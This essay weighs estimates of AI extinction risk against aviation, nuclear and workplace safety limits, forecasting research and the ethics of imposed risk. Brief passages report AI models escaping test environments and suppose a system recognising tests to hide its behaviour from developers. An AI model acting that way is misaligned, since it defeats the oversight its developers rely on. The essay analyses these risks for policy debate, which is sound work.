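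HSE also considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a one in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The figure comes from the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the danger to local people just tolerable after improvements. HSE calls all these numbers guidelines and says that the individual limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. Construction workers, for example, had a one in 21,438 chance of being killed in 1999/2000. In June 2025, HSE said it had no intention of changing the principles.

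### Comparing 10% with one in a billion

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the whole world for ten years, while the aviation limit of one in a billion covers one kind of failure, in one plane, for one hour. Dividing 10% by one in a billion is therefore misleading, because it makes AI look 100 million times too dangerous. An airliner that stayed in the air for ten years, with 100 catastrophic failure conditions all exactly at the limit, would have about a 0.9% chance of a catastrophe caused by its systems. A 10% risk is about 11 times higher, which is still a large gap.

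The same conversion works for the other limits, if we spread a 10% risk evenly over the ten years:

| Official limit | The limit | A 10% risk over ten years, in the same unit | How far above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure condition in an airliner | 1 in a billion per hour | 1.2 in a million per hour | 1,200 times |
| All system failures in an airliner | 1 in 10 million per hour | 1.2 in a million per hour | 12 times |
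| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 95 per year | 10 times |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 95 per year | 105 times |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because both figures are one person's chance of dying in a year from a danger that somebody else creates. It assumes that the catastrophe is extinction, as in Hubinger's estimate, and that the danger is the same every year. If all the danger came in the year somebody built the first superintelligence, the risk in that year would be 1,000 times the public limit.

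Unlike limits on individual risk, HSE's rule for large accidents takes account of how many people would die together. We could try to extend it by lowering the limit in proportion to the number of deaths. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be about one in 800 billion a year, and a 10% risk over ten years would exceed it more than eight billion times. This calculation deserves little weight, because HSE warns that the rule may not be valid even for a burst dam, and we can't infer anything about extinction from it. But it shows that the risk could exceed the limit by a factor of anywhere from ten to several billion, depending mostly on whether we count the danger to each person or the size of the disaster.

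The result also depends on whose credence is used. The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year, which is half the public limit but 50 times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. Someone who accepts that figure can't argue from these limits that AI development must stop, although HSE's approach would still oblige companies to take every reasonably practicable precaution. HSE mostly applies its limits to hazards with some record of accidents, and applying them to AI means relying on a credence where a regulator would normally want better evidence.

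### What Russell and Tegmark want calculated

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI companies should have to produce such evidence. Cumming quotes him asking for proof that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". Koch writes in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants developers to show before release that the risk is below a set threshold. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that he has also asked governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

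The nuclear comparison is weaker than it sounds. Koch puts the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year, while Russell, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), puts it at one in ten million. The NRC's objective for core damage is one in 10,000, which is much laxer than either. A better defence of Russell's threshold is that extinction is far worse than a meltdown. Even an extinction risk of one in a hundred million a year would mean 80 expected deaths a year worldwide.

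In the same interview, Russell says that the acceptable chance of extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and that AI systems are therefore "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Those multiples imply a risk of one in 1,000. Russell may have been spreading a 10% risk over a century, which comes to about one in 1,000 a year. The full 10% would give multiples a hundred times larger.

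A company could not prove a risk that low by testing alone. To be 95% sure that the yearly risk of losing control of a system was below one in a hundred million, it would have to run the system for about 300 million years without a loss of control. Aircraft engineers have the same problem and deal with it by combining parts whose failures they can observe. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. However, the FAA warns that supposedly independent parts may share a weakness, and it requires manufacturers to look for one. AI developers can also use one model to monitor another, but two models trained in similar ways may miss the same problems.

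Russell doubts that current methods can meet his standard. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects evidence about AI, quotes his comment in the 2024 edition of the safety index that it does not seem possible to give quantitative guarantees for "giant black boxes". His threshold would therefore amount to a ban on such systems, at least until someone finds a better design. He also signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

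Tegmark asks companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence, which he and his students call the Compton constant. He estimates it at 90%. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes governments will feel pressure to act if several companies calculate the probability by the same method.

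The name comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly approved the first nuclear test in 1945 after estimating the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls the story apocryphal and gives the estimate as less than 3 in 100,000. A Guardian report, reproduced in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives it as slightly less than one in three million, about 90 times lower.

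The physicists at Los Alamos calculated something more like a margin than a probability. They compared the heat that nuclear reactions in the air could release with the heat the air would lose, and found that the losses were always greater. Their report, completed in 1946, uses the term "safety factor". They could make this comparison because they knew the physics of both heating and cooling. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what keeps a superintelligence under control, so they have much left to discover before they can follow Tegmark's precedent.

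Tegmark and his students add that a company may have to pass the test many times, so the risk builds up as it would over a series of flights. With a 1% risk of losing control once a year, people would have a 90% chance of keeping control for ten years. With the same risk every month, the chance would be only 30%. The group therefore wants companies to take the risk less often as well as make it smaller.

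#### Rules without a number

Regulators can act even when nobody can calculate a believable probability. For evacuation slides and emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of setting a failure probability, because too many things can vary in an evacuation. When the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, HSE advises assuming that it will happen and concentrating on the consequences. Rules of this kind for AI could require outside testing or a reliable way to shut a system down, without anyone having to agree on a p(doom).

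HSE has also occasionally supported a complete ban. Britain prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a powerful carcinogen, because no control measure seemed reliable enough. But manufacturers could use other substances, so the ban cost them relatively little. Supporters of a pause in AI can cite the ban as a precedent only if they show that society can do without the most capable systems, or can get most of their benefits in another way.

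### The turbojet argument

Yann LeCun thinks people who demand proof of safety in advance have misunderstood how engineers make things safe. In May 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he responded on X to a call for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. He compared it to calling in 1925 for urgent work on controlling aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made such planes safe before the turbojet existed, and that they became safe through "decades of careful engineering and iterative refinements".

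The origin of the one in a billion figure supports LeCun. British regulators could work it out only because airliners had flown long enough, and crashed often enough, to have an accident rate. An engineer in 1925 could not have calculated it. But the regulators applied the figure to Concorde before it carried passengers, even though no supersonic airliner had an accident record. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger against demanding precise figures when a technology is in its early stages than against demanding them before a company releases a powerful new version.

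The usual reply is that engineers can refine a design only if they survive its failures. This applies equally to Rodney Brooks's comparison with the airplanes of 1910. After the Comet crashes, investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly changed the pressure until the cabin split. Later airliners were safer as a result.

LeCun's supporters can answer that AI's failures so far have been survivable for society and have taught developers a lot. Cumming mentions AI being used for large-scale cyber espionage and chatbots being implicated in suicides. The supporters' best evidence is the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026, small losses of control that the companies could study afterwards.

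Whether this continues depends on whether smaller failures of the same kind would come before a catastrophe. Metal fatigue usually gives such warning, because a crack grows before the part breaks and inspectors who know where to look can find it. Developers may get similar warnings if AI systems gradually become harder to control. But if a system can recognise a test and hide what it would do outside it, they may see nothing wrong until it is too late. The escapes show only that some warnings come early.

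Learning from failure also requires stopping when something fails. The authorities grounded the original Comets while engineers looked for the fault, and a redesigned Comet did not carry passengers until 1958. Someone who accepts the turbojet argument should therefore be willing to halt a type of AI system after a serious failure, much as Cal Newport proposes for unsupervised agents with hacking tools.

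Companies and governments may not react so quickly to AI failures. Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. If that executive is right, safety will depend on a disaster bad enough to change policy but small enough to recover from.

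## Accident records and personal probabilities

The accident rate that British regulators used for Concorde was a frequency, but an AI catastrophe has never happened, so any probability for one is a credence, or personal degree of belief. Both are written as percentages, so people who hear AI risk compared with plane crashes and fires can easily mistake one for the other.

### Counting crashes and fires

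In 2025 airlines had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, according to IATA (2026), their trade association. The average over the five years to 2025 was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights. If one flight in ten crashed, the world would have more than 10,000 crashes a day.

IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. Because single years vary this much, the industry watches the five-year average. The rate also depends on which flights we count. Over those five years, airlines based in Africa had 9.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights, about 50 times the rate of 0.18 for airlines based in North Asia. To estimate the risk of a particular flight, we have to choose a group of similar flights, which statisticians call a reference class.

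House fires are much more common. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics* page gives an estimate of 343,000 fires in American residential buildings in 2024. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Households (TTLHH)* (2025) gives 132.2 million households for that year, or one fire for every 385 households. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* repeats a separate estimate of one home fire every 96 seconds, or one for every 401 households. Cooking caused nearly half the fires, so the chance of losing the whole house is lower.

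If one household in 385 has a reported fire each year, a household has about a 10% chance of at least one in forty years. Evan Hubinger's figure for human extinction happens to be close to that, but readers who doubt it can only ask for the reasoning behind it, whereas they can check the fire figure by counting the fires again.

The plane comparison hides the difference between accident records and personal probabilities. No airliner has a record anywhere near one crash in ten flights, so the listener has to imagine engineers giving that figure. When the subject changes to AI, the listener may still trust the figure as if it came from accident reports.

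Shendruk criticises p(doom) as "a hunch with a percent sign". A rain forecast, by contrast, rests on physics and centuries of weather records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on more than 100 years of safety data. Shendruk lists estimates of p(doom) ranging from "more than 0%", by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, to more than 95%, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Shendruk adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any record people can consult will show no human extinctions, however high the risk was. A long run without plane crashes is reassuring because somebody would have been around to report a crash.

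### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Shendruk draws on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who made the argument in more detail two years earlier in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They contend that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar events, by calculating from a theory, or by pointing to a good record of past predictions. They think none of these methods works for extinction from AI.

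An insurer prices a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. There is never a single correct reference class, or set of similar cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of one.

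A good theory can make up for a missing record, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin the world's harvests. The lack of a precedent therefore doesn't rule out a sound estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, but AI has no equivalent of the physics used for asteroids. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, an assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor consider far shakier than anything in the asteroid model. Even if it is right, it has no bearing on whether people would keep control of AI.

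The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. We might trust someone who has called many elections correctly, but if the same person announced that aliens would land within a year, we would want to see evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that exaggerating rare dangers barely hurts a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring methods. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be confident from their scores which is better.

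This exaggerates the difficulty. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough, and if every question was about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Someone who gave 1% to 500 unrelated one-in-a-million events would expect about five to happen and would almost certainly see none. So we could catch people who greatly exaggerate rare dangers if we asked them enough questions about such dangers. The stronger part of the objection is that we still wouldn't know whether skill at predicting floods and coups carries over to AI.

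Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to researchers or companies making them for their own use. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI development must first justify their probability estimate. In the meantime, they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

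A household that followed this rule would never buy fire insurance, because the premium is wasted if the risk of fire is negligible. It might still rewire a kitchen that needed more sockets anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that households know how common fires are, so they don't need the rule. That is a fair answer, but it means they reject the insurance comparison for AI until someone can justify a probability, however large the possible loss.

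### Probabilities without a record

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended such numbers several times, most directly in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Suppose experts decide that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency would plan differently for each. A percentage just states more exactly what the experts already think.

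Alexander denies that giving a probability implies any particular amount of knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you have no idea which way. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. He also thinks critics misunderstand why people quote experts' figures. Reporting that a leading AI researcher puts the chance of global catastrophe at 20% is like reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. It tells the listener that a knowledgeable person has found some arguments convincing, though it isn't an argument itself.

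Alexander's main evidence is that some people are demonstrably good at estimating personal probabilities. When the forecasting team Samotsvety gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. An oil trader who needed to know the chance of a president's impeachment would make more money by using the team's figure than by guessing. If a number works in every way like the chance of an event, Alexander sees no reason to call it anything else.

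Alexander accepts that people should have less confidence in their probabilities about AI than in those about politics, but he disagrees that they know nothing. With no knowledge at all, he writes, they would have to put the chance that AI destroys the world at 50%, and nearly everyone who finds that absurd does so because they know that most technologies have not destroyed the world. (Even the 50% is doubtful, since someone equally ignorant might divide the future into extinction, a permanent loss of power and neither, and give each a third.) Alexander's own estimate is a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100.

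Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities in principle, but they doubt that anyone's probability for this event is good enough to justify a law. Alexander's best example does not remove that doubt, because we know Samotsvety's figures are reliable only from checking its many past forecasts against what happened. He shows that "10%" is a clear way to express an opinion about AI, but not how much weight that opinion deserves.

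#### The estimate behind doing nothing

Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives a different reason for using uncertain guesses. Policymakers can't avoid guessing at a technology's benefits and harms when they decide whether to rush it or regulate it. Grace would rather they used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unspoken guess of whichever official decides. Grace sees these guesses as a reason for more careful analysis, not for acting on the exact figures.

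We can often infer such an unspoken guess. US agencies value a life at $10 million, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at $3.4 quadrillion. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. It is worth its price if the risk is higher than about one in 34,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official has written down a probability. The government might instead doubt that the precaution would work, but that doubt also relies on an estimate.

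Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the two choices differ because a government that restricts people owes them a justification, while one that leaves them alone does not. This is a principle about liberty, and it doesn't make the risk any smaller. They also maintain that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, though they consider the risk impossible to estimate. These two claims are compatible, since we can know that worn brakes make a car more dangerous without knowing how likely it is to crash. But they need separate evidence that restrictions would increase the risk rather than reduce it.

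### What happened with the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle was a new machine, and experts gave very different credences for losing one on a given flight. It then flew often enough for us to compare those credences with the results. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

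NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If each flight had a 1 in 100 risk of losing the Shuttle, the chance of at least two losses was 39%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance was less than one in a million. Two accidents are far too few to estimate the true risk precisely, but enough to rule out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. collectSPACE, a space history website, reports that a later NASA study put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. NASA analysts describe the method in an abstract, *Shuttle Risk Progression*. They used what they had learned about the Shuttle over 30 years of flights to estimate how dangerous it had been at earlier stages.

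If the study is right, astronauts really did board a vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss would have been only about 7%. NASA may have been that lucky, but the study's risk estimates come from a model, and the run of successes is some reason to suspect they are too high.

#### What the engineers knew

The engineers' estimate was a credence, but they could base it on plenty of data about how often rockets had failed. NASA's range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. Managers objected that those rockets had carried no people. Because the Shuttle had a crew, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily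 very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

There had also been warning signs on earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong and there was no real safety margin. He compared the officials' trust in earlier successful flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

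However, the engineers disagreed about how likely the main engines alone were to cause a mission failure. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Rocketdyne's estimate was less than a thirtieth of Marshall's, so a passenger who wanted to trust the engineers would still have had to choose between their estimates.

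#### Why AI is a harder case

The Shuttle is good evidence that a personal probability can be worth acting on before there is an accident record. It also gives people a reason to distrust a very low official estimate when those who work on the machine keep seeing faults. Anyone who dismisses Hubinger's 10% only because there have been no AI extinctions to count would also have had to dismiss the warning about the Shuttle in 1980, before its first flight.

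But AI researchers have no record comparable to the 2,900 earlier rockets. They have seen models escape from test environments, which is like the seal damage in that the equipment did something its makers had not intended. Engineers could measure how deep the erosion went and how deep it had to go before a seal failed, but nobody knows how many steps separate an escape from a catastrophe, or whether escapes lead to catastrophe at all.

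The split between worried engineers and confident managers doesn't fit AI neatly either. Shendruk lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%, which is at least as high as the figure from the company's head of alignment science. And one disaster cannot show that worried engineers are usually right, because presidential commissions investigate failed launches, not the successful ones that engineers had dreaded.

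### How much the answers move

If experts were measuring something real, we would expect their estimates to be close together or to draw closer as they compared notes. Neither happened in late 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on threats to humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor give these results for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | A quarter answered no more than | Median | A quarter answered at least |
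|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert's figure was about eight times the median superforecaster's. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half of their answers spanning a range of nearly fifty to one. The organisers paid people for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

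Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters if they had to trust anyone, because research has found that trained forecasters do better than subject specialists. But that research concerned fields such as geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from their mistakes. We can't assume the advantage carries over to AI, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument about elections and aliens.

The wording of a question can affect the answers even more than who answers it. In their 2023 report on the tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues described a group who saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, this group's probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those people gave without this prompting.

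If an answer of 5% fell by a factor of a million, it would become one in 20 million, lower than the chance of a fatal accident on an ordinary flight. The same person might then refuse to board the plane or board it without worry, depending on how the question was worded.

Grace doubts that people who answer 5% in surveys of AI researchers really mean something like one in a million. Someone who believed that and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they were all confused attempts to express tiny probabilities. Grace adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has turned up only once. If it were widespread, she argues, researchers who think a lot about the subject should have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, but they haven't.

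These are good reasons to think that most of the researchers meant roughly what they said, but they don't explain why the other group's answers were so much lower. The lightning example may have pulled people towards small numbers, since the end of humanity seems like it should be less likely than a lightning strike. A scale from 0 to 100 may also pull people towards large numbers. Until someone repeats the experiment with people who are used to working with probabilities, we can't say which answer is closer to what respondents believe, or whether they had a settled belief before they were asked.

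### Half say 10% and half say zero

A passenger who hears conflicting estimates still has to decide whether to board. If the passenger trusts both halves of the experts equally, the estimated risk is still 5%. To bring it down to that of an ordinary flight, the passenger would have to give the worried half a weight of only one in 560,000. Disagreement among experts is therefore a poor reason to board, though it is a better reason to hesitate about AI policy, where refusal may mean giving up far more.

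The result depends on how we take the average. Suppose the optimists say one in a million instead of zero. The ordinary average is still 5%, but the geometric average, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is about one in 3,200. Forecasters sometimes prefer geometric averages because one very high answer has less influence on them. But if each group is equally likely to be correct, the passenger's chance of dying is the ordinary average, 5%.

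In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a competition about the future of AI, Bates warns that averages are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Bates calculates a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, but considers the whole spread of possible risks more informative than this single figure.

Disagreement among experts about a risk affects what to do next, though not whether to board. Imagine two planes, each with a 5% chance of crashing. For the first, the figure is a frequency, because one in twenty flights of that model has crashed for reasons nobody can detect beforehand. For the second, it comes from engineers who disagree about whether a part is faulty. An inspection is useless for the first plane, but it might show that the second plane's part is sound, and then everybody can fly. When uncertainty about AI comes from disagreement that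 research could settle, people on both sides have a reason to fund the research.

### Betting on unknown odds

Many people feel that an unknown risk is worse than a known one with the same average. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a famous example in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. You draw one ball and win $100 if it has a colour you have bet on:

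| Bet | Number of winning balls | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 30 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which makes sense if they think there are fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", and that makes sense only if they think there are more than 30. No single credence explains both choices. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know, which economists call ambiguity aversion. It is different from risk aversion, because the prize is the same in every bet.

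In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal account of a rule that fits these choices. A person following the rule considers all the probabilities that seem plausible, judges each option by the one that makes that option look worst, and chooses the option whose worst case is best. The last column of the table shows why this leads to a bet on red in the first pair and on "black or yellow" in the second.

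The rule seems to favour caution when applied to AI. Under it, if the plausible chance of a catastrophe runs from nearly zero to 10%, we should act as if it were 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor advise the opposite, which is in effect to test each policy against the lowest plausible risk. But it is hard to decide which estimates are plausible. If Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95% counts, lower estimates have no effect on the result, and the argument becomes about whose opinion belongs in the range rather than how likely a catastrophe is.

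The worst-case rule also applies to the precaution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is between 5% and 10% if AI development continues. If the most careful companies pause, it might fall to 0.5% because their rivals stop too, or rise to 12% because less careful rivals take the lead. With equal weight on both ends of each range, the pause has the lower average risk, at 6.25% against 7.5%, but its worst case is higher, at 12% against 10%. Anyone who fears that a pause would backfire can therefore use the worst-case rule to argue against it.

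Following the rule would also discourage safety research for another reason. A new line of research could plausibly achieve nothing, and in that worst case the risk is as high as before and the money is gone. Someone following the rule would therefore not fund the research, even if it would very probably work. By the same reasoning, a household would never buy an untested fire extinguisher, however cheap it was and however likely the house was to burn.

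## Risks people accept and risks imposed on them

A passenger who thinks the odds are too poor, or too uncertain, can choose not to fly, but nobody can opt out of the risk when a company builds a superintelligence. For nearly everyone, then, an AI catastrophe is an imposed risk, meaning one that others create for people who have not agreed to bear it.

Hardly anyone gets to choose whether to accept the risks of AI, so the comparison with boarding a plane is less accurate. But this lack of choice strengthens the complaint behind the comparison. Suppose an airline's staff carried sleeping people onto a plane. The passengers could object even if the plane was as safe as any other, because nobody had asked them. If it also had a one-in-ten chance of crashing, they could object to both the danger and the lack of choice, and the airline couldn't answer the complaint about choice by showing that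 the risk was reasonable.

People impose risks on one another all the time. Drivers put pedestrians in some danger without asking them, and airlines do the same to people in the towns they fly over. Anyone who objects to AI because nobody consented to it has to explain why these other risks are tolerable.

### Starr's thousandfold difference

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that brought a similar benefit.

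Starr inferred what risks people accept from accident records rather than by asking them, on the assumption that a society gradually settles on levels of danger it can live with. For each activity, he estimated the risk of death per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars, and plotted one against the other. Voluntary activities such as hunting and skiing lay along one line, and involuntary ones lay along another, with risks about 1,000 times lower for the same benefit.

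In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) repeated the analysis with Starr's data and found little support for the number. The involuntary line had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. The benefit of electricity was also uncertain. Starr put it at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave about $100.

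Starr proposed that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so that twice the benefit justifies eight times the risk. When Otway and Cohen fitted lines to the data, doubling the benefit went with about three and a half times the risk for voluntary activities and 64 times for involuntary ones. Lines with such different slopes cross, so the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk can be 1,000 at one level of benefit and 1 at another. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio speculative, although they agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk seem to matter.

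Starr counted commercial aviation as an involuntary risk, which complicates the plane comparison. He had some reason to, since passengers can't inspect the engines or take over from the pilot, and people whose jobs require travel may have little choice about flying. Voluntariness comes in degrees, and airline passengers have less of it than the comparison suggests.

Starr's method would be particularly misleading for AI, because it treats a risk that people live with as one they have accepted. If companies kept building more powerful systems for long enough, that would count as evidence that the public approved.

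### Choice, dread and catastrophe

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies. Their questions included how much safer each would have to be before its risk was acceptable. Participants also rated each on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once.

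The nine characteristics reflected two broader ones. The researchers called the first dread, which was high for risks that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level. The second was high for risks that are new, delayed, poorly understood and involuntary. Lack of choice was therefore one of several things that distinguished the most worrying technologies. In 1980 Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein suggested that people who seem to object to involuntary risks may really be objecting to catastrophes. *Facts and Fears* (2009), an online summary of their paper, explains that hazards people don't choose, such as nuclear power, also tend to be the ones that could kill many people at once.

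Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans. Dread had become more important, and lack of choice and lack of control now contributed more to it. Some of their results show how hard it is to separate these influences:

| Activity | Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | How many times safer it should be |
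|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 6.0 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 6.0 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.7 to 7.9 |
| Skiing | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.1 to 12.1 |

A figure below 1 in the last column means that participants would accept the activity being more dangerous. The comparison between flying and nuclear power supports Starr. Participants thought both could kill many people at once, but they wanted only nuclear power, the less voluntary of the two, to be safer. The other rows are evidence against him, since participants wanted the largest safety improvement in skiing, the most voluntary of all 30 activities. With so few participants, some of these figures may be due to chance, but they don't support a fixed ratio between chosen and imposed risks.

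Regulators make a smaller distinction than Starr did. Britain's Health and Safety Executive tolerates ten times as much risk for workers, who have at least chosen their jobs, as for members of the public.

An AI catastrophe would be involuntary, uncontrollable for most people, new, fatal and as large as a disaster can be, so we can't tell from these studies which of these features people object to. We also can't tell whether the objection is justified, because people can dread something harmless or feel calm about something they have every right to refuse.

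### A right not to be put at risk

Philosophers have proposed theories of when one person may put another at risk. These theories are easiest to compare when applied to a developer that takes the danger seriously. Suppose it puts the risk from its own project at 10%, roughly Evan Hubinger's figure for AI as a whole, and keeps building.

The simplest theory, that nobody may expose another person to a risk of death without that person's consent, would stop the developer but also almost everyone else. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and no driver has asked permission from everyone they might hit. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the example of lighting a gas stove to make coffee. This creates a tiny risk of an explosion that kills the neighbours, but nobody thinks it violates their rights.

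A natural response is that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Robert Nozick, who believed in strong individual rights, admitted in 1974 that it is hard to say where the threshold should be. It also can't be the same for every harm, since a risk that is acceptable for a broken window may be far too high for a death. This uncertainty doesn't help the developer, because it is hard to think of a threshold that would protect people from reckless drivers but allow a 10% chance of killing everyone.

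A threshold works less well when several developers each add to the danger. If ten companies each create an independent 1% risk, all of them are below a limit of 2%, but the public faces a total risk of 9.6%. The limit would have to apply to the whole industry, and then no company could show it was complying without knowing what its rivals were doing.

Nozick also asked what we owe to people whom we stop from doing something risky. Someone barred from driving because of epilepsy loses something most people rely on, and Nozick thought the people made safer by the ban should compensate the driver. He worded the principle so that people who want to play Russian roulette on others against their will would be owed nothing. It covers important activities that nearly everyone takes part in, and building a superintelligence isn't one of them. By this reasoning, a government could stop the developer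 without paying for the lost profits. The principle leaves open what the government would owe to patients who had hoped for a cure.

### A fair system of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts instead from the premise that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though other considerations can override it. He considers exposing someone to risk acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

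Driving can meet this condition. When you and I drive, we put each other at risk, but we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. People who don't drive also benefit from ambulances and deliveries. But some risks on the road don't meet the condition. A drunk driver adds danger without any benefit to the rest of us, and a town that sends all its lorries past the poorest houses shares the risk unfairly.

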